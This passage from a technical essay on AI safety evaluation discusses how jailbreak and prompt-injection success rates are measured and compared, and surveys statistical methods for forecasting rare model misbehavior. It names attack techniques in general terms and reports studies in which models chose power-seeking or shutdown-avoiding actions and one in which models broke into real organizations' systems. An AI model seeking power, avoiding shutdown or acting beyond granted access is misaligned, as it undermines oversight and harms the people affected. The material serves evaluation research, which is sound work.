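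p / [p + (1 − p)d].

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01 and each failed attempt gets the attacker blocked with probability d = 0.1, the attacker has a 9.2% chance of ever succeeding. Without blocking, the attacker would have a 63.4% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and would almost certainly succeed within 1,000.

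## When two published rates can be compared

Someone choosing between two models, or two attacks on a model, usually has one published percentage for each. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, comparing the percentages is sound if two conditions hold. The percentages must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare (*conceptual coherence*), and each must measure its quantity accurately (*measurement validity*). Comparing a one-try rate with an any-of-100 rate fails the first condition, and using a judge that errs differently on the two models can violate the second.

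Researchers usually compare jailbreaks by attack success rate (ASR). Despite its name, most jailbreak studies report ASR as the share of goals achieved, rather than the share of attacks that succeed. A goal might be getting instructions for a phishing website. A study that allows more attacks per goal can therefore report a higher ASR without having a better attack.

### One response against the best of 392

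The main example comes from a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues. On Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 89% for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for an established one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG).

GCG adds a string of characters to the prompt and refines that string over 500 steps. Huang's team generated one response with the final string and judged it. Their own method leaves the prompt unchanged and varies the decoding settings, which are the temperature and the rules for excluding unlikely tokens. They generated eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per prompt. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge evaluated that one.

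The 31% is a one-try rate, while the 89% is close to an any-of-392 rate. Even a prompt that elicits a bad response only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of eliciting at least one in 392 independent tries.

Under the limits in the previous section, an any-of-392 rate of 89% is compatible with an average success rate per response anywhere from 0.23% to 89%. GCG's 31% falls inside that range, so the two published figures don't show which method is more likely to work on a single try. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 tries as well, by using 392 of the strings it produces as it runs.

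### Why the best-of-49 rate rose

Huang's team also concluded that some decoding settings make a model more vulnerable. To check this, Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat. They used the same 100 prompts and 49 settings but sampled 49 responses per prompt at every setting, or 240,100 per model. They could then compare the share of bad responses at each setting with the share of prompts that had at least one bad response in 49.

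On the 13B model, the share of bad responses stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature and with sampling rules that allowed more unlikely tokens.

The two rates behaved differently because the prompts' elicitation probabilities spread out at higher temperatures. At low temperatures, a prompt gets nearly the same response every time, so its probability is close to 0 or 1. At higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to elicit the behavior, while others went from almost no chance to a small one. These changes roughly canceled out in the average.

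The same average rate can go with very different best-of-49 rates. In a hypothetical set of 100 prompts, if 20 always work and the rest never do, the average and best-of-49 rates are both 20%. If those 20 instead work 60% of the time and the other 80 work 10% of the time, the average is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is 99.5%.

So for the 13B model, most of the apparent gain from changing the settings came from counting the best of many responses. The evidence is less clear for the 7B model, because its share of bad responses rose noticeably with temperature.

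### Repeating the plain request

A comparison can also be unfair because the baseline gets fewer tries. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, allowing about 50 tries per prompt, but they sent each unmodified prompt only once. Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in their study, complied with 31% of the unmodified prompts, while the best jailbreak reached 88%.

Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 prompts to this model 50 times each without any jailbreak, at a temperature of 2.0, and got at least one success on 83% of them. Most of the gap between 31% and 88% could therefore come from the extra tries. They caution that the 83% and the 88% aren't directly comparable because different judges scored them, although they expect the two judges to agree on most responses. Many of the other jailbreaks scored below 60% on this model, more than 20 points lower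 than the 83%, and a change of judge is less likely to explain a gap that large.

Some of the prompts behind both figures don't ask for anything clearly harmful. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one where any answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy at the time. They found seven borderline and two harmless. So even a fair comparison on these prompts would partly measure how willing a model is to answer ordinary questions.

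### Judge errors over many tries

Changing the judge can reverse which of two models appears safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a rule-based judge gave an attack success rate of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

Repeated tries raise the chance of at least one false positive, just as they raise the chance of at least one bad sample. If a judge wrongly flags each harmless response independently with probability f, the chance of at least one false flag in k harmless responses is 1 − (1 − f)^k.

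| Tries per scenario | f = 1% | f = 0.1% | f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 392 | 98.1% | 32.4% | 3.8% |

With a 1% false-positive rate and 100 tries per scenario, a model that never misbehaves would appear to do so in 63% of scenarios.

Missed misbehavior matters less as the number of tries grows, because the judge needs to catch only one bad response. Suppose a scenario has an elicitation probability of 5% and the judge catches 80% of bad responses, with no false positives. The measured one-try rate is 4% instead of 5%, a fifth too low. Over 100 tries, the measured rate is 98.3% instead of 99.4%. A judge whose false positives and misses balance on single responses will therefore overstate an any-of-100 rate.

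To keep the chance of at least one false flag in 100 tries below 5%, a judge must wrongly flag fewer than about one harmless response in 1,950. Confirming this accuracy would take nearly 6,000 harmless responses with no false flags. Having a person read everything the judge flags is usually easier. In a test with 50 scenarios and 100 tries each, a judge with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 50 responses at most.

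### Fifty requests, a hundred answers each

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a test of exactly this size. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, 100 times each and without any jailbreak. The temperature was 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. In their main experiment, with one response per request, three automated procedures had found no successes at all. With 100 responses per request, the results were very different:

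| Procedure | When a request counts as a success | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | At least one response contains none of the listed refusal phrases | 100% |
| Trained classifier | The response that a separate scoring model ranks highest gets a risk score above 0.5 | 80% |
| Qwen3 30B, a language model with written instructions | At least one response doesn't refuse and scores above 0.5 for being specific and convincing | 50% |
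| Manual inspection | A person considers at least one response a success | about 42% |

Keyword matching gave 100% because every request got at least one response without a listed refusal phrase. Some of those responses were incoherent text that repeated words from the request.

The 42% isn't a reliable reference either. Nguyen and colleagues call it an informal observation based on subjective judgment, and they haven't checked the Qwen3 judge against independent labels. They do report that the manual review largely agreed with Qwen3 on the requests it counted as successes.

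Very few errors could produce the remaining difference. Suppose that the manual count of 21 requests is right, and that the 25 requests Qwen3 counted include all of them. If Qwen3 wrongly flagged about one in 670 harmless responses, that would account for the other four requests. A judge with so few false positives would look nearly perfect in a check on single responses.

Despite their disagreement, all four methods showed that a model that refused a request at first often answered when the request was repeated. The experiment was run only once, on one small model from 2023, so it is unclear how often this happens with other models.

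The choice of judge also changed which attack looked best. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attack methods on three small models. Translating requests into languages with little training data ranked first under keyword matching, with an ASR of 96.0%, but last when Qwen3 was the judge, with 2.7%. The researchers read 50 responses that the scoring model had selected for one of the three models, and 31 of them only translated the request back into English.

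A method that wraps requests in a fictional story scored 0% with the classifier but 37.3% with Qwen3, so Qwen3 isn't simply a stricter judge than the others. The fictional-story method also overtook another method when Nguyen and colleagues changed the number and arrangement of tries.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures

Companies that buy AI agents have to make similar comparisons from the developers' own reports. In spring 2026, they could read that 31.5% of prompt injections in Anthropic's browser test succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 without safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a score of 0.963 (higher is better) for robustness to known prompt injections in connectors, which link a model to outside services.

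OpenAI's score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5 can't be compared with Anthropic's attack success rates for Opus 4.8. If the score meant that 3.7% of attacks succeed, GPT-5.5 would be more than eight times as resistant as Opus 4.8 without safeguards. With safeguards, Anthropic's rate was 0.5%, which would make Opus 4.8 seven times as resistant as GPT-5.5. As VentureBeat pointed out, the tests covered different parts of the products and used different kinds of attack. OpenAI also didn't say how many scenarios or attempts it tested, so readers can't tell whether the 3.7% is a share of attempts, attacks or scenarios. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, made the same complaint and added that the 99.8% score of the previous model, GPT-5.4, was too high for a realistic test.

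Even OpenAI's own scores are hard to compare from one report to the next. The July *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists GPT-5.5's score on the connectors test as 1.000 instead of the earlier 0.963. In a test that simulates conversations about mental health, GPT-5.5's share of acceptable messages fell from 0.981 in the April card to 0.820 in the July card, so its rate of unacceptable messages rose from 1.9% to 18%.

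The three older models have identical scores on both tests in the two cards. OpenAI may have tested a newer version of GPT-5.5, since it says comparison values come from recent versions of earlier models and "may vary slightly". Or it may have changed the tests and kept the old scores for the older models, in which case each row of the July table mixes results from the old and new tests. In a note to another table, OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change, and that readers generally shouldn't compare scores across cards.

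OpenAI has since added attack success rates, a more familiar unit, to the GPT-5.6 card on August 3, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). An automated attacker called GPT-Red succeeded in about 0.05% of direct attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol. Indirect attacks, which hide the instructions in outside material such as emails or web pages, succeeded in an average of 3.77% of attempts in OpenAI's tests. That figure comes from a different test and a different model than the similar 3.7% for GPT-5.5.

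These rates count attempts, as Anthropic's 31.5% does, but the attackers differ. OpenAI had also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6's defenses. A model's success rate against an attacker it has trained with may be of little use in predicting how it would do against a new one.

Rates from a single company can also measure different things. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives an attack success rate for Claude Opus 5 of zero across 129 browser scenarios, and of 2.0% after 15 attempts on a test by the security firm Gray Swan. The zero must apply to the model with safeguards, because attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios without them. The 2.0% is an any-of-15 rate without safeguards.

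The Gray Swan test comes closest to a fair comparison between the two companies, because Anthropic ran the same pool of attacks, with the same number of attempts, on its own models and OpenAI's. However, OpenAI's public service may have added safeguards.

### What a report should state

A tester who only wants to prove that a model can misbehave needs a single convincing example. A tester who publishes a rate for others to compare should state at least the following:

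- what one sample is (a response, a conversation or a whole agent run) and whether the percentage counts samples or scenarios;
- what the judge counts as misbehavior, and the criterion for counting a whole scenario;
- the number of tries, k, chosen before the results are in;
- which scenarios the test includes and how the testers selected them;
- the number of samples and bad samples for each scenario.

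Studies need to state the criterion even when a rate has a standard name, because the same name can refer to different criteria. Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies use "Top-1" in two senses. In some, a goal counts if any of the attack texts achieves it. In others, the Top-1 rate is the success rate of the single best text across all goals. If three texts each work on a different third of the goals, the rate is 100% in the first sense and 33% in the second.

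Testers should also say whether they stopped sampling a scenario after its first bad sample. Suppose every scenario has an elicitation probability of 10% and testers sample each one until they get a bad sample. The average of the scenarios' observed shares of bad samples will then be about 26%, because a scenario whose first sample is bad counts as 100%. Pooling all the samples avoids most of this error.

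Nguyen and colleagues recommend that attack studies also send the unmodified requests, with the same settings and number of tries, so that readers can see how much the attack adds beyond repetition. Attacks compared on the same number of responses can still differ in effort, because some need far more computation to prepare. Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to report the judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack method, because an overall figure can hide errors that favor one model or method.

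Few studies report even the uncertainty of their results. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, in which only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

Repeated sampling can be expensive, especially for long agent runs, but a developer that reports an any-of-k rate has usually paid for the samples already, so publishing the full table of counts adds almost no cost. For Anthropic's browser test, the table would contain 129 pairs of numbers for each model and setting. A developer that can afford only one run per scenario can still report a per-sample rate, as long as it doesn't claim to know how the model behaves under retries. Saving the individual results can also avoid the cost of rerunning experiments. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new ones because the existing records weren't detailed enough to reanalyze.

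Testers can publish the counts without the prompts, which addresses a more serious objection, that the tables could reveal the test and let developers train on it and attackers learn from it. Testers can give each scenario a random number and keep that number the same for every model, so readers can still compare two models scenario by scenario.

If even that seems too revealing, testers can publish a much shorter table. With ten samples per scenario, it has eleven numbers: how many scenarios had zero bad samples, how many had one, and so on up to ten. From these, readers can calculate the per-sample rate, apply any per-scenario criterion that depends on the number of bad samples, and estimate the any-of-k rate for up to k = 10. But readers can't match scenarios between models or reweight them to fit their own use.

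A table of counts can't show whether the judge was right, so somebody outside the company has to read a selection of the responses, including some the judge didn't flag. Some of those responses may contain dangerous instructions, so the developer may reasonably show them only to an auditor bound to secrecy.

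## Forecasting misbehavior at scales too large to test

Even a full table of counts from a reliable judge covers only the scenarios and tries that were tested. As Jones and colleagues note, a typical test has hundreds or thousands of queries, while widely used models answer billions a day. If 1,000 responses include no misbehavior, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), which would mean three million incidents per billion responses.

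Larger tests can detect rarer misbehavior, but some will still be too rare to detect. When Williams and colleagues simulated the deployment of GPT-5.4, they put the lowest rate at which they could detect a new kind of misbehavior at about 0.003%. At that rate, a billion responses would include about 30,000 incidents.

A test's average can also be far too low because the test misses the most dangerous scenarios. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability 0.000001 in nearly all scenarios, but with probability 0.5 in one scenario out of 100,000. Its per-sample rate is about 6 in a million, and five sixths of that comes from the rare scenarios. A random test of 1,000 scenarios has a 99% chance of including none of them. The testers would then estimate a rate of 1 in a million, even if they measured every elicitation probability perfectly. If the test did include one of the rare scenarios, the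 estimate would be about 80 times too high.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to extrapolate. Some forecast misbehavior over more scenarios, some forecast it over more retries, and others estimate the tiny probability of misbehavior in a single scenario.

### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities for a deployment of n queries, where query i has elicitation probability p_i:

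- *Worst-query risk* is the highest of the n elicitation probabilities, max p_i.
- *Behavior frequency* is the share of queries with p_i above a threshold τ, which is a per-scenario rate.
- *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one bad response when the model answers each query once, 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n). This is the any-of-n rate for fresh draws.

All three forecasts depend on how the highest elicitation probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Q(n) is the forecast of worst-query risk for n queries. The forecast of behavior frequency is 1/n for the n at which Q(n) equals the threshold τ. Aggregate risk is forecast by simulating a deployment with randomly drawn probabilities, using measured values for most queries and forecast values for the riskiest ones.

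To forecast Q(n) beyond the size of the test, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They then fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores in the test, where S is the share of queries scoring above ψ. The slope a is negative because fewer queries score above a higher ψ. Setting S to 1/n gives −(log n + b)/a, the score that one query in n exceeds, which they convert back into a probability.

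In the invented example below, the testers have 1,000 queries, so they can measure only the first two rows. The other two come from extending the line.

| Share of queries at or above this level | Elicitation probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.00000001 | −2.91 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0001 | −2.22 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.01 | −1.53 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 0.1 | −0.83 |

Each row adds 0.69 to the score, which halves the number of zeros in the odds, from one in 10^8 to one in 10^4, then one in 10^2 and one in 10. With only one logarithm, the same two measurements would give a probability of 1 for the third row and an impossible 10,000 for the fourth. The second logarithm keeps every forecast below 1.

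If the line continues all the way up, this model's average elicitation probability is about 5.7 in a million, and 100,000 queries have a 44% chance of producing at least one bad response. The average among the 1,000 test queries would typically be about 50 times lower, which would give an estimated chance of only about 1%.

The straight line is an assumption. Under extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, the largest values of many kinds of random quantity follow one of three patterns. In one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of values above a threshold falls in a straight line as the threshold rises. Jones and colleagues expect the scores to follow this pattern by analogy with the way a model's errors shrink during training, but they justify the assumption mainly by how well the forecasts work.

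### How well the forecasts worked

The main experiments concerned instructions for making or handling 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to help without refusing wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the information. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries as the test set and up to 90,000 others to simulate deployment.

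In most of these experiments, the team chose one harmful sentence per substance and multiplied the probabilities of its tokens to get the probability that the model would respond with exactly that sentence. This takes little compute, requires no repeated sampling, and works for extremely small probabilities, but it misses responses that give the same information in other words.

Forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 86%, but only for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.) The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% of forecasts must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

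The forecasts did better than a simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores and had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The simpler method also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the ten highest scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

To forecast behavior frequency, the team used the probability of a single telling keyword, given the start of the harmful sentence. They made forecasts only when almost no test query exceeded the threshold. These forecasts were off by a factor of six to seven on average, compared with at least 2,000 for the simpler method.

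Aggregate risk can be high even when the risk from each query is tiny. If each of 500,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one bad response is 99.3%, although anyone who retried a single query 100 times would almost certainly see no bad responses. Forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

In a smaller experiment that came closer to what developers want to know, the team sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku at least 100 times on each of 10,000 queries and counted the responses that contained the keyword anywhere. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query's probability of producing such a response would exceed 50%. However, the keyword is a crude measure, because a refusal or a wrong answer can contain it too.

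### Power-seeking and self-preservation

Misbehavior can also depend on the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a company gives a model for a particular product. Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts for assistants with different jobs and personalities. They then asked the model to choose between two actions, one of which involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Each system prompt was a scenario, and p_i was the probability that the model would choose the misaligned action with that prompt.

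The forecast of the highest p_i was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The advantage was smaller on questions where no system prompt in the test had pushed the probability above 50%, with the forecast off by 14 points and the simpler method by 18. Developers would most need a forecast in those cases. When the team averaged over sets of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

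Jones and colleagues warn that the questions were few and artificial, and that a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does when it can act freely. In all their experiments, they also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so they didn't test what happens when the kind of query changes. In real deployment, users find new uses for a model and attackers adjust to its refusals.

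Relying on the ten highest scores also makes the forecast sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test. In the invented example, if the score along the line rose 30% less with each tenfold increase in queries, the forecast for one query in 100,000 would drop from 10% to 3%.

### More retries on the same scenarios

Predicting the risk from someone who keeps retrying the same request requires a different forecast. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes SABER, a method for predicting the any-of-N rate from fewer than N tries per scenario.

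They assume that the elicitation probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. Its density is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1), and its mean is a/(a + b). The share of scenarios in which all N tries fail is the average of (1 − p)^N over this distribution:

Γ(a + b) Γ(b + N) / [Γ(b) Γ(a + b + N)] ≈ [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × N^(−a)

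Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers. For large N, the share of scenarios without a success therefore shrinks as N^(−a). In one simulation, Feng and colleagues set a to 0.4 and b to 4, which gives the following rates:

| Tries per scenario | Beta distribution | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 40.7% | 61.4% |
| 100 | 73.6% | 99.99% |
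| 1,000 | 89.4% | nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | 95.8% | nearly 100% |

If every scenario has the same elicitation probability, nearly all of them produce a success within 100 tries. If the probabilities follow the Beta distribution, about a quarter of the scenarios don't, because many have probabilities close to zero. After that, each tenfold increase in tries leaves about 40% of the remaining scenarios without a success, since 10^(−0.4) is 0.398.

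The parameter a describes how many scenarios have probabilities near zero. A smaller a means more of them and slower growth. (Feng and colleagues say the opposite in one passage, but it contradicts their formula.)

To make a forecast, they try each scenario n times and find the a and b that best explain the counts of successes. The best version of the method then starts from the measured any-of-n rate and uses only a to extend it:

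forecast for N tries = 1 − (1 − measured rate for n tries) × (n/N)^a

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests, using 12 combinations of three attack methods, two models and two judges. From 100 tries per request, they forecast the share of requests for which at least one of 1,000 tries would succeed. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, according to the abstract and the 12 errors in the results table, although the paper's introduction gives 1.25.

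The comparison method had an average error of 12.04 points. It puts each request's observed success rate into the formula for independent tries, so a request with no successes in 100 tries is assumed never to succeed. SABER instead uses the other requests to estimate how many of the requests with no successes have a small chance of succeeding.

The 1.66-point error is low partly because six of the 12 true rates were above 97%, which left little room for a forecast to be too high. Nine forecasts were too low, and the worst was 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%. The forecasts and the true rates also relied on the same judges, so a judge that wrongly flagged harmless responses would have inflated both without increasing the error.

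Which of two attacks succeeds more often can change as the number of tries grows. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, a method that randomly changes letters and capitalization succeeded on fewer requests in one try than a model trained to write attack texts. The random method had overtaken the trained model by 15 tries, and with 1,000 tries it succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the trained model. Someone who tested only one try per request would have picked the wrong method as the bigger threat from a persistent attacker.

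### Polynomial and exponential growth

SABER's forecast always approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows, because a Beta distribution gives no scenario a probability of exactly zero. If some scenarios are effectively immune, the forecast will be too high, as the forecast from a Beta distribution was for the older attack results on Claude Opus 4.5.

It can also be too low. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, show that growth over many tries depends on the safest scenarios, because the others have already produced a success. Their formula for the share of scenarios with no success after k tries is, for large k, proportional to

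k^(−ν) × e^(−μk).

The number μ equals −log(1 − p_min), where p_min is the lowest elicitation probability, and ν describes how rare scenarios close to that minimum are. If some scenarios have probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and only the power of k remains. Halder and colleagues call this polynomial growth. The Beta distribution is a special case with ν = a.

If even the safest scenario has some minimum chance of misbehavior above zero on each try, the share of scenarios with no misbehavior eventually falls exponentially as the number of tries grows. With a minimum of 1%, at most 0.004% of scenarios would show no misbehavior in 1,000 tries. A SABER forecast with a = 0.4 and b = 4 would put that share at 10.6%.

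Halder and colleagues tested open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and found polynomial growth when they sent harmful requests unchanged. Adding text designed to break the model's safeguards could make the growth exponential. For Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, most plain requests had elicitation probabilities near zero, but with the added text the lowest was about 10%. The researchers conclude that the type of growth depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training.

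The evidence for stronger models is thinner. Halder and colleagues report that growth stayed polynomial under attack for a model they call "GPT-Turbo-4.5", but their list of tested commercial models has "GPT-Turbo-3.5" instead. If they meant the older model, the result is little evidence about strong ones. They also derive both kinds of growth from a mathematical model from the physics of magnets, which offers a possible mechanism, but the simpler argument about the safest scenarios doesn't depend on this derivation.

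Any fixed list of scenarios has a lowest elicitation probability. If that probability is above zero, growth must eventually become exponential, but the change may come too late to matter. In a list of 159 scenarios drawn from SABER's example distribution, the lowest probability would typically be less than one in a million, and the polynomial formula would work for hundreds of thousands of tries.

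### Estimating one very small probability

Both kinds of extrapolation need good estimates of small elicitation probabilities, and ordinary sampling requires many samples to produce them. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues first measured how often such probabilities matter. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small models and sampled 10,000 responses to each request at a temperature of 1.

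| | Requests with a harmful response at temperature zero (one sample) | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With 10,000 samples per request, even a very accurate judge can produce many false flags. But if the judge erred equally often on each model, Olmo's result implies that false flags affected at most about 18% of requests, so they can't explain most of the 74% for Llama 3.1 8B.

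To avoid taking so many samples, Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They sample from an altered version of the model in which harmful responses are common. To correct for the alteration, they weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of samples.

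Suppose the original model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 samples, the altered one does so 20% of the time, and each harmful response is 2,000 times as likely under the altered model. Out of 500 samples from the altered model, about 100 will be harmful, each with a weight of 1/2,000. Their weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives about 0.0001, the original model's true rate. Sampling the original model 500 times would have a 95% chance of producing no harmful responses.

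Angell and colleagues make a model less safe by adding a fixed vector to its activations as it generates text, which makes it less likely to refuse. They adjust how strongly and for how long they do this to keep the altered model close to the original. Their estimates from 500 to 1,000 samples matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples.

The method is right on average for any altered model that can produce all the same responses, but a single estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose half of the original model's harmful probability comes from a type of response that the altered model gives only once in 100,000 samples. An estimate from 500 samples will usually miss that type and be half the true value. About once in 200 attempts, the samples will include one such response, and its weight of 5 will make the estimate roughly 100 times too high.

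Angell and colleagues could check their estimates only where 10,000 ordinary samples had produced at least one harmful response. The experiment therefore doesn't confirm the far smaller probabilities they also report, such as 5 in a trillion.

They also found that a scenario's elicitation probability can change greatly with its wording. They had xAI's Grok 3 rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability for Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the riskiest of the 25 wordings. A tiny probability for one prompt therefore doesn't mean the probability will be tiny when someone else words the same request differently.

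Angell and colleagues then used the estimates for 30% of these wordings to accurately predict the chance that the worst of n wordings from the other 70% would exceed a given risk. The split was random, so almost every request had wordings in both groups. The result is therefore good evidence about new phrasings of familiar requests, but not about new kinds of request.

### The claim of 30 times fewer runs

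Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also use a less safe version of a model, but they extrapolate from it. They blend the next-token scores of Alibaba's Qwen 3 4B with those of a copy whose tendency to refuse has been removed. As the original's share of the blend grows, harmful responses become rarer, and once their rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line. For example, if the rates were 10%, 1% and 0.1% when the original made up 60%, 70% and 80% of the blend, the forecast for the original alone would be 0.001%.

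The factor of 30 measures how well the method sorts prompts, which is easier than estimating their probabilities. A method could sort prompts perfectly and still overestimate every probability tenfold. Pernice and Aranguri took prompts with no harmful response in 100 samples and asked which would produce at least one in 100,000 samples. Their method separated those prompts from the rest as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many samples.

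They also report beating importance sampling, but they sampled directly from the copy that doesn't refuse, while Angell and colleagues tuned their altered model to stay close to the original. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method is better when each is done well. Importance sampling also becomes more accurate with more samples, whereas more samples won't fix an extrapolation if the true relationship isn't a straight line, and so far the evidence that it is one comes from a single small model.

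### Rarer events and closed models

For much rarer events, even finding a few examples to tune the altered model can take too much computation. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, avoid the need for examples by retraining a copy of the model to make the event more likely, using a score that improves gradually as the copy gets closer to producing it. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original, and they strengthen it when a few samples start to carry most of the weight.

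The researchers tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, for which they had independent estimates of the true probability. For one family of events with probabilities below one in ten million, their method was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the retraining it required. With GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, 95% of the estimates for such events were within a factor of about 16. The researchers chose these events because they could check the answers. To apply the method to real misbehavior, such as an agent deleting important data, somebody would first have to devise a score that rises as the agent gets closer to doing it.

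All these methods need access to a model's internals or at least its token probabilities, so outsiders can't use them on most commercial models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's responses. It searches in steps for rare prompts that cause extremely long or repetitive output. If researchers keep the worst tenth of prompts, generate similar ones, and repeat this twice more, they reach the worst thousandth. If 20% of the prompts there exceed the target length, the estimated probability that a prompt exceeds it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02%.

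They applied this to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open models, with as few as 200 responses per estimate. However, their prompts come from random numbers converted into tokens, and the results change with the model used for the conversion. They describe the probabilities as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as estimates of what happens in real use. The stepwise search also needs a measure of degree, such as length, because a yes-or-no judgment doesn't show whether the search is getting closer.

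### What each method assumes

The methods extend a test in different directions, so they can fail separately.

| | What it extends | Main assumption | Where it would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Number of scenarios | The highest scores follow a straight line | A dangerous kind of query missing from the test |
| Feng and colleagues | Retries per scenario | Probabilities follow a Beta distribution | Immune scenarios, or a minimum risk in all of them |
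| Angell and colleagues | Precision in one scenario | The altered model misbehaves in the same ways as the original | Bad responses that the altered model rarely gives |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Precision in one scenario | The logarithm of the rate falls in a straight line | A bend in the line near the original model |
| Yang and colleagues | Precision in one scenario | A gradual score leads toward the event | Misbehavior that has no such score |
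| Eshra and colleagues | Rarity of prompts | Severity comes in degrees | Yes-or-no behavior, or prompts unlike real ones |

A developer could combine several of these methods by drawing scenarios from real traffic, estimating each small p_i by importance sampling, and using the line through the highest scores to forecast aggregate risk over many more scenarios. This would remove the reliance on one fixed harmful sentence, but errors would carry over from each step to the next. For example, if the altered model failed to produce a common form of misbehavior in the riskiest scenarios, the line would start too low.

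The line is also specific to the source of the queries. Pernice and Aranguri note that it may reflect differences in how harmful a dataset's prompts are, more than variation in a model's responses within a given scenario. If the developer changed the program that writes the queries, the forecast could change even if the model stayed the same.

No statistical method can make up for a kind of scenario that the source of the tests never produces. Anthropic's models broke into real organizations' systems during tests in which a partner had mistakenly given them internet access. A forecast based only on correctly configured tests would have had no data on that situation, however many tests it used.

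Of the forecasts in this section, only those of Williams and colleagues were checked against a real deployment. Most of their estimates were within a factor of two to five, but they sampled directly and didn't try to forecast events too rare to appear in the simulation. The largest deployment that Jones and colleagues simulated had 500,000 queries, drawn repeatedly from a pool of 100,000. Going from a test of 1,000 queries to a billion would mean extrapolating across six orders of magnitude, about twice as many as anyone in these studies has checked.

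## Which measure fits which threat

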